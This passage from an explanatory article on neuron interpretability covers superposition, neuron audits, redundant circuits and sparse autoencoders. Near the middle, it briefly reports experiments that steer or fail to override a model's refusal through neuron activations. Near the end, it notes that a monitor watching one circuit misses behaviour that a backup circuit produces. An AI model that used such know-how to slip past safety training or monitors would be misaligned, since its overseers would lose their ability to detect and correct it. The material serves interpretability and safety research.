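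The five-arrow arrangement is worth it only if the bad combinations are rare. If each feature appears in 1% of pictures, independently of the others, the network will misread about 0.05% of pictures. If it instead gave each neuron one feature and left out the other three, it would miss something in about 3% of pictures. However, if each feature appeared in half of the pictures, the five-arrow arrangement would misread about half of the pictures.

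In a real model with 4,096 dimensions, two random directions typically have a dot product of about 0.016, compared with 0.31 between neighbouring arrows here. A large network could therefore store many more features than it has dimensions, with little interference between any two of them. Interference does the least harm between features that seldom occur together, so superposition is a reason to expect unrelated features to share a neuron.

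### What an edit to such a neuron would change

An engineer who wants the small network to stop recognising cats could set the first neuron to zero. This erases the arrow for cats, but it also shortens the arrows for cars and maps from 1 to 0.95 and those for snow and violins from 1 to 0.59.

The change in direction does more damage than the shortening. With only the second neuron left, the directions for cars and snow both point straight up, so the later layer can tell them apart only by strength. A picture of snow now scores 0.56 for cars and 0.35 for snow, so the network detects a car and misses the snow. In the same way, it mistakes violins for maps. Pictures of cars still score highly for cars (0.90), but they also score 0.56 for snow, so the network detects snow that isn't there. The engineer's attempt to remove one feature has disrupted the other four.

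This edit would seem to work perfectly if tested only on pictures of cats. Targeting the cat direction instead of the neuron would not help, because in this example the two are the same. To leave other meanings intact, the edit would have to subtract the cat direction only when a cat is present, which requires a separate cat detector. The need for such a detector is one reason for the interest in sparse autoencoders.

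The example also shows how superposition could escape notice. The pictures that activate the first neuron most strongly are all of cats. Cars and maps activate it less than a third as strongly, so someone who looked only at the top examples would label it a cat neuron. The negative pole would look mixed, however, because snow and violins are equally strong there.

### The V-shape reading

Cammarata, who helped present the cat-and-car neuron as a problem in 2020, no longer thinks it mixes unrelated things. He now thinks it detects V shapes. In extracts from his October 2026 essay, reproduced by thezvi, he says he reached this view after looking again at a grid of the neuron's images, which he had seen hundreds of times, and wondering for a few seconds what one thing they might show.

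The best evidence that the neuron detects V shapes, rather than cats and cars, comes from its response to other pictures. According to IBTimes UK, it also responds to V-shaped flames and foxes' faces, while rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. Hindustan Times adds that it responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. A detector for cats and cars would not be expected to respond to a flame.

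They would count for more if Cammarata predicted them in advance, because people readily find a theme in examples they have already seen, as the annotators in the BERT study did even with random directions. A drawing of a plain V that doesn't resemble a cat or a car would be a harder test. Cats' legs also need explaining, because although two legs can form a V, so can many other things.

Cammarata reports that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred similar neurons, each of which detects a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share. As far as he knows, no one had noticed them. When he gets stuck on a neuron, he asks how he would describe it to someone else without using a group of nouns such as "cats and cars", which hides what the pictures have in common.

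Ablating the neuron would affect both cats and cars on either reading, but the side effects are easier to predict if it is a V-shape detector. An engineer who knows about the V shape can guess that pointed flames will be affected and snails' shells won't. If the network had combined cats and cars arbitrarily, knowing about both wouldn't help the engineer guess what else the neuron responds to.

Evidence from one well-chosen neuron can't rule out superposition in the rest of the network. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers of the same classifier and found additional curve detectors that filled gaps in the known set. The autoencoders also split some polysemantic neurons into parts with more specific meanings. So InceptionV1 seems to represent at least some features that have no neuron of their own, as superposition predicts.

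### Recursive generalisation

Many neurons don't have a common theme as simple as a shape. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixtures to something he calls recursive generalisation, in which a developing neuron comes to detect things related to what it already detects, and then things related to those. His example is a neuron that first detected "iy", then "diy", which contains those letters, and then "do it yourself", which means the same as "diy" but doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself" among the top examples would probably call the neuron polysemantic.

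Recursive generalisation is nearly the opposite of superposition. A network that uses superposition saves space by combining features that rarely occur together, so they can be as unrelated as a cat and a violin. In recursive generalisation, one neuron combines meanings because they are similar in some way that the network uses. Cammarata says he helped propose both explanations and that he, like the field, favoured superposition until recently.

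He also thinks researchers have often blamed the neuron for their own failure to understand it. Their tools may be too crude or their descriptions poor, and sometimes a badly designed architecture or bad training data may have stopped the network from learning properly. In one frontier language model, he found a neuron that responded mostly to "pr" but also to some Bengali and to web addresses containing strings in Base64, which encodes data as random-looking letters and digits. The strings decoded to "pr" words, and translating the Bengali also led him back to "pr", though he had first thought the mixture must be arbitrary.

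A commenter on *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* raised a related possibility, that a model might use concepts people don't recognise. For example, if a direction tracks the entropy of a physical system, a researcher who knows little thermodynamics might think its examples are unrelated, even though they all have a precise quantity in common. This is a fair warning against calling a neuron polysemantic too quickly, but the possibility is very hard to rule out, since any mixture could in principle reflect a concept that nobody has thought of yet.

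### What the 2026 audits counted

Cammarata's broader claim rests on audits of whole models. In Qwen3-32B, he counted 90% of neuron poles as having one main job, though these often had small related offshoots. About 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. He says he found similar results in much larger models, including Kimi K3.

Cammarata has also gone back to GPT-2 XL, which allows a closer comparison with the 1.7% from 2023:

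| Audit | Model | Unit counted | Standard | Share that met it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons | Explanation predicts at least half of the variation in activation | 1.7% |
| 2026 | GPT-2 XL | Neurons | One main meaning | About 70% |
| 2026 | Qwen3-32B | Neuron poles | One main job | About 90% |

The 70% comes from a random sample of 500 neurons. Its sampling error is about four percentage points in either direction, which is too small to explain the difference from 1.7%. Better tools probably account for some of the difference, since GPT-4's explanations in 2023 were worse than people's.

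But the standard also became easier to meet. A neuron can have one main role and still fail the 2023 test because it responds to only some instances of the thing described, or because its weaker activations follow another pattern. Even the average score of 0.61 that Choi and colleagues reached on a newer model corresponds to only about 37% of the variation. Running the 2026 descriptions through the 2023 test would show how much of the improvement is real.

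Counting poles instead of neurons can also hide unrelated meanings within a neuron. GPT-2 XL's neurons barely go negative, so each has effectively one pole. A neuron in Qwen has two, one positive and one negative, and the audit could count both as clean even if they are unrelated. If the two poles were independent, about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons would have one main job on each side. Some of these would still have two unrelated jobs, and an engineer who set such a neuron to zero would lose both.

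In a model with a million neurons, the 2–4% of poles not yet understood would be 40,000 to 80,000 poles. Even a few unexplained neurons could matter for safety, since Liu could switch Qwen3-4B's replies into Chinese with a single neuron.

Cammarata calls the audit preliminary, and IBTimes UK reports that the technical companion paper has not yet been published. *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (Exame, 2026) notes that the essay separates observations from proposed explanations and speculation, and that it doesn't claim to have explained every mixture in every model. Some public reaction was less careful, and thezvi quotes predictions that interpretability is now almost solved, along with a comment that interpretability researchers mostly thought the essay was "fine".

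### When related meanings count as one

Nanda's main objection to the audits is that they define a single meaning too loosely. If a neuron counts as having one job whenever each of its meanings is related to some other one, a long enough chain can connect almost anything. With the "iy" neuron, for example, "do it yourself" could be linked to flat-pack furniture, and furniture to Sweden. A neuron that responded to both "iy" and Sweden would then count as having one main job with related offshoots, although an engineer who knew only about "iy" would have no reason to expect that editing the neuron might affect how the model handles Sweden.

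Cammarata would probably reply that there was a reason the network grouped these things, and that researchers should treat them as grouped meanings of one neuron. That may be a good description of how the neuron developed, but for predicting the effect of an edit, the length of the chain matters more than its origin. One link from "iy" to "diy" barely harms the prediction, while four or five links make it useless.

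Some of his descriptions are specific enough that they could easily turn out to be wrong, which is a point in their favour. One neuron tracks, in his words, "a sense of righteousness when a bargain purchase turns out to work better" than an expensive one. Anybody could test this with stories in which the cheap product works, the expensive one works, or the bargain hunter feels nothing. A description such as "programming contexts" is compatible with far more activations, so we learn much less when it fits.

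Chris Potts, a co-author of the 2023 study that found high error rates in GPT-4's explanations of neurons, has called for rigorous evaluation of the new claims. Using a fixed procedure to divide each neuron's behaviour into separate meanings can make the counting less subjective. *NeuronScope* does this with a series of language-model agents, and its results look very different from Cammarata's. It found an average of 4.5 to 5.5 meanings per neuron in the tested layers of Llama-3.1-8B, and 2.2 to 2.5 in those of Gemma-2-2B and Qwen3-4B.

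First, GPT-4o reads a neuron's top examples and lists every plausible cue. It then splits the list into single conditions, such as "activates when the '#' symbol appears in comments". Another model turns each condition into a vector that represents its meaning, and a clustering algorithm groups similar vectors. Each group counts as one meaning. Finally, GPT-4o rewrites each group's description up to five times, keeping the version that best predicts the neuron's activations.

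This tends to overstate the number of meanings, because the groups come from differences in wording, not in what the neuron does. For example, NeuronScope lists three meanings for neuron 12085 in layer 5 of Llama: the word "Rolla", towns known for a notable institution, and town names worldwide. The Transluce description mentions Corvallis, Fort Collins, Auburn, Rolla and other American cities, often near the name of a university. Rolla is a town with a university, so the first meaning falls within the second and the second within the third, and Cammarata would surely count all three as one job.

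Neuron 8893 in the same layer shows a different problem. Its six final descriptions include Python comments that start with "#", unfinished code, faulty code and plus signs that mark added lines, all of which are common in programming text. The early drafts also mentioned words such as "calculate" and "compute", but that theme doesn't appear in the final list. So the procedure split one theme into several and apparently lost another that was more distinct.

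NeuronScope also studied the 200 neurons in each layer that were active most often. These are probably more mixed than typical neurons, because a neuron that responds to many different things will be active often. NeuronScope's averages therefore don't directly contradict the 90%, but they do show that the same neuron can be counted as having one meaning or five, depending on who or what does the grouping.

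### Weaker activations look more mixed

A sorting test avoids counting meanings. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, used one to compare neurons with transcoder features in Gemma 3 4B, treating each pole of a neuron as a separate unit. In each trial, a language model received ten excerpts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, then had to assign a new excerpt to one of the two units. Guessing would be right half the time, and the task is easy when a unit's excerpts share a clear theme.

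When the ten excerpts were those with the strongest activations, neurons did about as well as transcoder features. Shabalin and Piotrowski then ranked each unit's excerpts by activation, divided them into ten equal groups and drew one from each. On this broader selection, neurons did noticeably worse than transcoder features. Strong activations had a recognisable theme, but weaker ones often didn't. We would expect this pattern from the first neuron in the five-feature example, which looks like a pure cat neuron until someone examines its weaker activations.

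Even the broader selection left out the weakest activations, because it included only excerpts where the neuron was among the most active in its layer. Neurons might compare less well over their whole range, though weak activations may matter less to the output. Shabalin and Piotrowski kept only the strongest few dozen activations in each layer, added a trained correction, and found that the model's predictions stayed closer to the original model's than they did with transcoders.

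The test can also give a high score to a neuron with two clear but unrelated meanings. Suppose five of a neuron's excerpts are about cats and five are about cars, while the other neuron's are all about contract law. The judge will easily assign a new excerpt about a cat to the right neuron. The good results at the top therefore don't prove that neurons have a single meaning even there.

Shabalin and Piotrowski closely examined a neuron that is hard for anyone to explain, neuron 5039 in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. They asked the model to translate the Russian word for "red" and found that three neurons in that layer were active on the Russian word. One responds to various colours and the word "color". Another responds to words that sound alike, such as "red", "ted" and "teddy". The third, neuron 5039, responds to "red" and "transparent". It also activates strongly on words such as "clarity", "display",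 "visible", "appear" and "redirect".

A supporter of recursive generalisation could say that most of these words concern what people can see, and that "redirect" is included because it begins with "red". A sceptic would count at least two meanings and call that explanation an excuse. In either case, the model seems to reach "red" by combining the neurons, since "red or transparent" and "some colour" together leave only one sensible answer. This can work whether or not a neuron's meanings are related, as long as the other active neurons determine which meaning applies.

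Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for such groups more systematically in 50 randomly chosen neurons from the same layer. For each neuron, they took up to 4,096 contexts that strongly activated it and sorted them into 16 groups by which other neurons were active at the same time. A language model given examples from two groups assigned a new example to the right group 93% of the time. Its accuracy was still 76% when the examples came instead from the four neurons most closely associated with each group.

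A neuron's activations often fall into recognisable groups, and its neighbours are good predictors of which group applies. But the method always produces 16 groups, whether or not the neuron has 16 meanings. High accuracy shows that the groups differ, but not whether they are related. "Rolla" and "Corvallis", for example, would also be easy to tell apart.

The most direct evidence that models represent things without a dedicated neuron comes from common two-word phrases such as "social security". Shabalin and Piotrowski searched the first six layers of Gemma 3 4B for the single neuron and the single transcoder feature that best detected each of 1,500 phrases, then checked whether the text that activated each detector most contained the phrase. It did for 75.6% of the phrases when the detector was a transcoder feature, but for none when it was a neuron. Yet eight neurons together could separate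 a phrase from near misses, such as "security" without "social" before it, with an AUROC of about 0.98 or higher in each of those layers.

The information is therefore spread over several neurons. That fits superposition, but it also fits a simpler account in which some neurons respond to "security", others respond to the word "social" earlier in the text, and the model combines them. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure how far the original model represents the additional features that transcoders find.

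The result also depends on the model's design. Gemma 4 26B-A4B is a mixture-of-experts model, which has many small MLP blocks per layer and uses only a few for each token, so it has far more neurons than Gemma 3 4B. In Gemma 4 26B-A4B, the best neuron's top example contained the phrase 20.1% of the time. Both sides would expect this, because with more neurons, unrelated meanings have less need to share one, and Cammarata also says that bigger models learn narrower neurons.

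### A measurement that could decide between the two views

Superposition and recursive generalisation both allow a neuron to have other meanings besides a clear main one, but they differ on how those meanings relate to the main one. The best way to decide between them would be to measure how similar the meanings within a neuron are, compared with meanings taken from different neurons in the same layer.

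Researchers could start with the groups that Shabalin and Piotrowski produced. They could take excerpts from the full range of a neuron's activations, group them without writing any description, and show judges pairs of groups. Half the pairs would come from the same neuron and half from two different ones, without the judges knowing which. If networks pack features together only because they rarely occur together, groups from the same neuron should be no more alike than groups from different neurons. If recursive generalisation is right, they should be much more alike for most neurons, not just the memorable ones.

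Results in between are quite likely. Perhaps 80% of the pairs within a neuron would be clearly related and the rest would look like chance. An engineer could then estimate how often to expect a side effect that no one could have guessed.

A second check would deal with Nanda's worry about loose definitions. Researchers could make fake neurons by mixing the top examples of two randomly chosen poles, then give them to the same people or models that audited the real ones. If the auditors rarely found one main job in the fakes, the 90% would be convincing. If they found one in 80% of the fakes, it would mean far less. Write $c$ for the true share of poles with one job, and suppose the auditors always recognise those. Then

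$$0.9 = c + 0.8\,(1 - c)$$

which gives $c = 0.5$. An auditor that inventive would report 90% when only half of the poles had one job.

A neuron's training history could provide further evidence. Exame reports that Cammarata proposes to study how neurons develop during training. Saved copies of a model from different stages would show whether the "iy" neuron learned "diy" before "do it yourself". If unrelated meanings appeared in a neuron at about the same time, with no intermediate steps, that would favour superposition.

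An engineer needs to know whether a description of a neuron predicts the effects of an edit, including effects on inputs that activate the neuron only weakly. Researchers can test that without first agreeing on what counts as one meaning. They would give someone the description and a set of new inputs, ask which outputs will change when the neuron's activation is set to zero, and then set it to zero to check. For the cat-and-car neuron, the description "V shapes" would pass this test only if the outputs changed for pointed flames as well as for cats and cars, and changed little for a snail's shell.

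## Whether a function is spread over too many neurons to follow

Even if the "V shapes" description passed that test and every other neuron had an equally good one, an engineer might still be unable to say why the network gave a particular answer, because the answer could depend on how thousands of neurons combine. This objection is separate from the one about mixed meanings.

The alignment researcher Jacob Hilton argues that researchers also have to explain how neurons connect into circuits. This can take much more work than finding the neurons, as it did for the subject-verb circuit that Arora and colleagues traced.

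The connections matter because a unit's effect depends on which later units receive its output. Researchers writing in the online journal Transformer Circuits Thread describe how two learned features can both be active on a prompt but connect to entirely different later features, so that only one affects the model's output. Looking at the later features helped the researchers distinguish features that looked similar. The same should be true of neurons.

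Nanda is more worried about guarantees. According to Hindustan Times, he thinks researchers may be able to understand some of what a neuron does, but will find it hard to be sure they haven't missed anything. His joke about pointed objects and socks involved just two neurons, but the neurons in Llama-3.1-8B form about 105 billion pairs, so nobody can check every pair by hand, let alone every group of three. Tracing the circuit behind a known behaviour would answer Hilton's point for that behaviour, but it wouldn't answer Nanda's, because it would leave out behaviours that researchers hadn't thought of.

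### Backups and combinations

Suppose neurons A and B each have an activation of 1 when someone asks a model for the capital of France. A later neuron, C, lowers the logit of "Paris", but A and B both keep C inactive:

$$C = \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - A - B), \qquad \text{lead} = 3 - 5C$$

The lead is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of its closest rival. Normally C is ReLU(−1) = 0 and the lead is 3. If we set only A or only B to zero, C is ReLU(0) = 0 and the lead is still 3. If we set both to zero, C becomes 1, the lead falls to −2 and the model gives the wrong answer.

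Researchers call this an interaction, because the joint effect differs from the sum of the single effects:

$$I(A,B) = \text{effect}(A,B) - \text{effect}(A) - \text{effect}(B) = 5 - 0 - 0 = 5$$

An engineer who pruned every neuron that seemed useless on its own would delete both A and B. Relying on gradients would lead to the same mistake. C's input is −1, well below ReLU's threshold of 0, so a tiny change in A or B has no effect and both gradients are zero. Integrated gradients capture the joint effect if A and B change together. As both rise from 0 to 1, each neuron's gradient is 5 for the first half of the path and 0 for the rest, so each scores 2.5 and the two scores add up to the joint effect.

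A and B are both active all the time, so this is plain redundancy. In self-repair, the backup becomes active only after something else stops working. Backup attention heads do this, and *The Hydra Effect* describes later layers that compensate for an ablated earlier layer. Normalisation can also make up for some of the loss automatically. If the residual stream is (3, 4), its length is 5, and dividing by the length turns the second number into 0.8. If an ablation removes the 3, the length falls to 4 and the second number becomes 1. For a single neuron in a large model, this change would usually be tiny.

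Two neurons can also combine in the opposite way, so that the model produces an output only when both are active. For example, the lead could be −2 + 5 ReLU(A + B − 1). The table shows the lead in both cases:

| Active neurons | Either is enough | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 3 | 3 |
| Only A | 3 | −2 |
| Only B | 3 | −2 |
| Neither | −2 | −2 |

Nanda's example belongs in the right-hand column. Someone who switched on the neuron for pointed objects, and later the one for socks, would see nothing wrong either time. But an engineer who knew about the combination could break it by removing either neuron. When either neuron alone is enough, the behaviour is easier to find, because switching on one neuron produces it, but harder to stop, because the engineer has to remove both.

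### Why the choice of coordinates matters

A function can also look spread out just because of the coordinates researchers use to describe it. Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) give an example in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*. A network could represent "noun" as (1, 0, 0), "singular" as (0, 1, 0) and "animal" as (0, 0, 1), so that each concept has its own coordinate. If the network contains no nonlinear steps, these could be replaced with (0.5, −3, 2), (1.5, 7, 4) and (6, −2.5, 1) without changing its output. Every concept would then use all three coordinates.

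This works because the next layer can undo the change. If $r$ is the original vector, $W$ the matrix that reads it and $R$ the change of coordinates, then

$$(W R^{-1})(R\,r) = W r$$

In a transformer's residual stream, $R$ has to be a rotation or a reflection, because normalisation divides by the vector's length and the three new vectors above have different lengths. But in a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, a suitable rotation can still turn a direction that uses one coordinate into one that uses all 4,096 equally, with 1/64 or −1/64 in each. If the weights change to match, the model's outputs stay exactly the same. So the number of residual stream coordinates that a function uses isn't fixed.

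The same trick fails inside an MLP block, for the reason Olah gave. The activation function works on each neuron separately, so in general

$$\mathrm{act}(R z) \neq R\,\mathrm{act}(z)$$

An engineer can still reorder the neurons, or double a neuron's up row and halve its output vector, without changing the network's output. Neither change spreads a function over more neurons, so the number of neurons a function uses is a real property of the network.

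Solinsky and Pakhomov also use changes of coordinates to explain mixed neurons, such as a unit in ResNet-50 that responds to both lipstick and wild boars. This can't be the whole explanation, because that unit's activation comes out of a ReLU, which fixes the axes. But a network with fixed axes can still spread a function over many neurons, and researchers have to run experiments to find out how many it uses.

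### Searching for groups without choosing the behaviour

Most circuit studies start with a behaviour the researchers chose, which might be unusually simple. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues at Goodfire (2026) started with neurons instead. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text. For each prompt, they multiplied every neuron's activation at the last token by its gradient and kept the top five neurons in each layer.

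They then linked pairs of neurons that appeared together more often than their separate frequencies would predict, and used a clustering algorithm to divide the linked neurons into groups of at most 128. They tested these groups on another ten million prompts by measuring how much an ablation changed the model's probabilities for the next token. Their measure, KL divergence, is 0 if the probabilities don't change and about 0.7 if an ablation halves the probability of a token the model was certain of.

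A group counted as explaining the contribution of a set of layers to a prediction if it passed three tests:

1. Setting the group's neurons in those layers to zero caused a divergence of at least 0.7.
2. Setting all the MLP neurons in those layers to zero also caused a divergence of at least 0.7.
3. Keeping the group and setting the other neurons in those layers to zero caused a divergence of at most 0.2.

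In the last two tests, the team left on a few neurons that were important on more than a fifth of all prompts.

One group of six neurons helps the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top choice was "essential", but without the group it was "crucial". Across 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", removing the six neurons caused a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four neurons that are nearly always important, and removing the other 86,006 in the same six layers, caused a median divergence of only 0.053. Attention and the other 26 layers still worked normally, so the six neurons don't make the prediction by themselves.

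Removing nearly all the neurons in those layers did less damage than removing just the six, with a median divergence of 3.15. The other neurons probably push the model towards different words, and without the six there is less to balance them. Adding up the effects of single neurons could not have predicted this interaction either.

The group also contains a lot of redundancy. Shilov and colleagues tested all 64 combinations of its neurons on 100 prompts, with the rest of the six layers still mostly switched off:

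| Neurons removed from the group | Average divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06–0.07 |
| The strongest neuron and one particular other | 0.65 |
| Those two and a third | 2.20 |
| All except the strongest | 0.68 |
| All six | 4.56 |

The strongest neuron can perform most of the function alone, yet removing only that neuron makes almost no difference, which the researchers call "redundant voting". In a different group, which copies names from earlier in the text, a single neuron was critical, and removing it raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. So a small effect from removing one neuron is weak evidence that it has no role, but researchers can't assume that every group has backups.

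### How much of the model such groups cover

The groups explained at least one layer's contribution for 10.3% of the prompts, compared with about 3% for a random baseline. Stricter requirements lowered the share:

| Maximum size of the group | Layers it must explain | Share of prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 128 neurons | At least 1 | 10.3% |
| 128 neurons | At least 4 | 8.7% |
| 128 neurons | At least 12 | 3.3% |
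| 16 neurons | At least 1 | 6.7% |
| 16 neurons | At least 8 | 2.5% |

That leaves about 90% of prompts without a small group that passed, but this doesn't mean 90% of the model's behaviour is spread over too many neurons to follow. The method looks only at the last token, so it misses groups that work across several positions, and it lets a neuron belong to only one group at each setting of the clustering algorithm. A prompt also counts as unexplained if other layers compensate for the ablated ones, because the tests require the prediction to change. On the other hand, the count of explained prompts is generous, because a group may account for only one layer out of 32.

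The behaviours were mostly simple. When a language model sorted one set of groups into categories, 42.3% of the groups completed common phrases such as "each other", and 19.5% made particular words less likely. Only 3.7% retrieved or computed something, including an eight-neuron group for addition and a 42-neuron group for multiplication. Shilov and colleagues suggest that a network may benefit from giving a frequent, exact task its own neurons, but they add that frequent behaviours are also easier for their method to find. None of the categories resembles deception or planning, so these results don't show whether the behaviours that matter most for safety are concentrated in a few neurons.

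Exploratory experiments on Gemma-2-2B also gave mixed results. Its neurons were typically active on 10–25% of tokens, and most had no obvious pattern, but a few could change the model's answer. The experiment compared "The capital of the state containing Dallas is" with the same sentence about San Francisco, and ranked neurons by attribution patching. Copying activations from the San Francisco prompt into the Dallas prompt changed the answer from Austin to Sacramento in 9 of 12 runs. In late layers, as few as five neurons were enough. All the runs used the same pair of prompts, so they show little about how common such small groups are.

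The method worked less well on harmful requests. The base model tended to repeat such a request unless an earlier conversation had led it to start answering. Copying 200 neurons' activations from that conversation was enough to change the first word of the reply. In the chat-trained version, the same method changed the logits but didn't overcome the model's refusal. That required copying the whole residual stream at every layer and position. Refusal might therefore be spread over much of the model. However, Liu found that single neurons could control many safety-trained behaviours in other models, so it's also possible that the ranking missed the right neurons or that the copied activations were too weak.

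### One answer, several sets of neurons

Finding a small group of neurons that matters doesn't show that it's the only one. Cammarata's essay describes a group of 18 "Lion King" neurons in Qwen3-32B. The model answered a riddle with "Scar", but answered "Simba" after Goodfire removed the group. The probability of "Scar" fell to 0.24, compared with 0.91 after removing 18 random neurons. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked how much of such a group is necessary.

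Yavuz used smaller models and groups of 12 neurons to make it feasible to test all 4,096 subsets of each group. The models were given two-step questions such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" A model has to get from the film to Simba and from Simba to Scar. Yavuz copied the 12 neurons' activations from a question that needed only the first step, "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and checked whether the model now preferred "Simba".

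| Model | Questions | Answer changed | Median size of the smallest set that changes it | Two sets with no neuron in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 4 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 2 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 2 | 7 of 8 |

The last column shows the number of questions for which two non-overlapping sets of neurons could each change the answer. Copying the activations of 12 random neurons never changed the answer.

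Simple arithmetic can explain some of this. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 and copying the activation of any one of four neurons lowers the lead by 2. Any two of them will change the answer, so the four can be split into two separate pairs that each work. If the lead were 7, it would take all four. Yavuz's results fit this pattern, with separate sets for 13 of the 15 answers with a lead below 4 but only 4 of the 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the results, so the exact numbers should be read with some caution.

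Changing either of Yavuz's separate sets is enough to change the answer, whereas A and B are backups, so an engineer has to remove both. The experiment shows that there are often several ways to break an answer, but not that the model has several mechanisms that can each produce it. Yavuz cites more direct evidence for that from *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026), which found structurally different circuits in large language models that were all sparse and faithful for the same task. In one of these circuits, no single connection was indispensable.

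Across the three models, only 22 of the 2,112 pairs in Yavuz's groups had a joint effect that differed clearly from the sum of their single effects. Larger sets had on average about 80% of the sum of their members' single effects. But Yavuz chose neurons that had large effects on their own or high gradients. A and B have neither, so this method would not have picked them.

Cammarata expects the size of modern networks to help. In an extract that thezvi reproduces, he argues that understanding a whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts people care about, because each explanation limits what neighbouring parts could be doing. He would map the neurons first and look for something like deception afterwards, since he expects it to consist of smaller parts that nobody can name in advance. Mostly additive effects would help this plan, because a good map should then predict what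 a combination of parts will do. But if many neurons interact as strongly as A and B, a map of single neurons could be accurate and still give the wrong prediction.

### Whether a group works on other questions

A group of neurons that explains a behaviour should also work on new examples of it. Yavuz's groups had much the same effect when the question was reworded, and the ranking of their 4,095 non-empty subsets hardly changed. The neurons reduced the right answer's lead by more than 150% on their own questions, enough to reverse it, but typically by only 9–18% on other two-step questions. So each group was largely specific to its question, and an engineer couldn't use the "Lion King" neurons to control two-step reasoning in general.

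However, copying in the same neurons' activations from an unrelated two-step question also reduced the right answer's lead by 85–92%. Much of the change therefore came from disrupting the normal answer rather than from supplying the main character's name, Simba.

A similar effect across many questions can also be a bad sign. In Qwen3-0.6B, Yavuz found 12 neurons whose removal reduced the right answer's lead by 27% on multiple-choice questions about capitals. Removing them had a similar effect on ten new questions, while removing random neurons did almost nothing. These results would usually suggest a circuit for capitals, but replacing the neurons' activations with their values from other capital questions changed nothing. The activations were typically about 2.5 in size and varied by only about 0.12 between questions, so zeroing them removed a nearly constant signal that the model relied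 on.

Yavuz selected new groups of neurons for each model, because there is no reason to expect neuron 692 in one model to match neuron 692 in another. The general pattern appeared in all three model families, but it may not hold for much larger models, since Yavuz used at most 11 questions per model and tested no model above 1.7 billion parameters.

### Repairs when several circuits can do the job

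If several circuits can produce a behaviour, an engineer may correctly identify one of them and still fail to remove the behaviour by disabling it. In the example with A and B, keeping only A preserves the full lead of 3, so the circuit {A} has a perfect faithfulness of 1. But removing A also leaves the lead at 3, because B is enough to produce it, so {A} has a completeness of 1 when it should be 0. The circuit {A, B} has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. An engineer who wants to remove a behaviour should therefore check what the neurons outside the circuit can still do.

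The near-perfect completeness of the subject-verb circuit is reassuring because it means that the MLP neurons outside the circuit couldn't produce the right verb on those sentences, so they contained no entirely separate backup. The circuit's 200 neurons could still contain several smaller circuits.

For debugging, Yavuz recommends reporting the sizes of all the sets that can change an answer, the model's original lead, and two comparisons, one using activations from similar questions and one using random neurons. If the lead was tiny, "these neurons caused the error" may mean only that they were among many that could have changed the answer. The engineer might do better to look for what made the lead so small.

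Redundancy makes a behaviour easier to produce than to prevent. To produce it, an engineer can use whichever circuit is easiest to steer, but preventing it means blocking every circuit that can produce it. If those circuits all share a neuron, as may be the case for the group that copies names, removing that neuron could be enough, but removing any single neuron from the "an" group would have almost no effect.

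A monitor on one circuit will also miss the behaviour when another circuit produces it. The engineer can remove the first circuit, look for prompts on which the behaviour survives, and trace the circuit that produces it there. Each round removes more neurons that may have other uses, and the search can find only the circuits that its prompts activate.

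## Learned features and sparse networks as alternatives to neurons

Training shapes neurons to perform a task, whether or not people can interpret them. If a network represents concepts as directions that span many neurons, as superposition predicts, researchers may do better to find and study those directions instead of individual neurons. They could also train a different network whose neurons are less able to mix concepts.

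### How a sparse autoencoder finds directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network with one very wide hidden layer. It takes a vector $x$ from the model, such as the residual stream at one token, converts it into a long list of feature activations $f$, most of them zero, and rebuilds $x$ from the rest:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

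The first step is the encoder, which detects features. The second is the decoder. Column $j$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of feature $j$, and the reconstruction $\hat x$ adds up the directions of the active features. Training minimises

$$\text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat x \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j$$

The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a penalty on activity, which pushes the network to reconstruct each vector from few features. Each decoder column must have length 1. Otherwise the network could halve the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by halving every activation and doubling every column.

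This penalty teaches the network to underestimate activations. If the correct activation of a lone feature is $a$, the loss is lowest at $a - \lambda/2$. A TopK autoencoder avoids this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the $K$ largest activations. For some of their transcoders, Shabalin and Piotrowski instead used a penalty that equals $\lambda \tanh(4f_j)$ for a feature with a direction of length 1. An activation of 1 then adds almost the same penalty as an activation of 10, so the total penalty is roughly proportional to the number of active features.

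In the network with two neurons and five features, a picture of a cat gives the activations (1, 0), and an autoencoder with $K = 1$ that had learned the five arrows would correctly represent them as "cat, 1". A cat in the snow gives (0.19, 0.59), which is 0.62 times the arrow for cars. The autoencoder would represent this as a faint car, because that reproduces the vector perfectly with one feature instead of two. So the smallest set of features that reproduces a vector isn't always the correct one, though such coincidences should be much rarer in thousands of dimensions.

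### What a transcoder changes

An autoencoder trained on the output of an MLP block can describe what the block wrote, but not what made the block write it. A transcoder reads the block's input and predicts its output:

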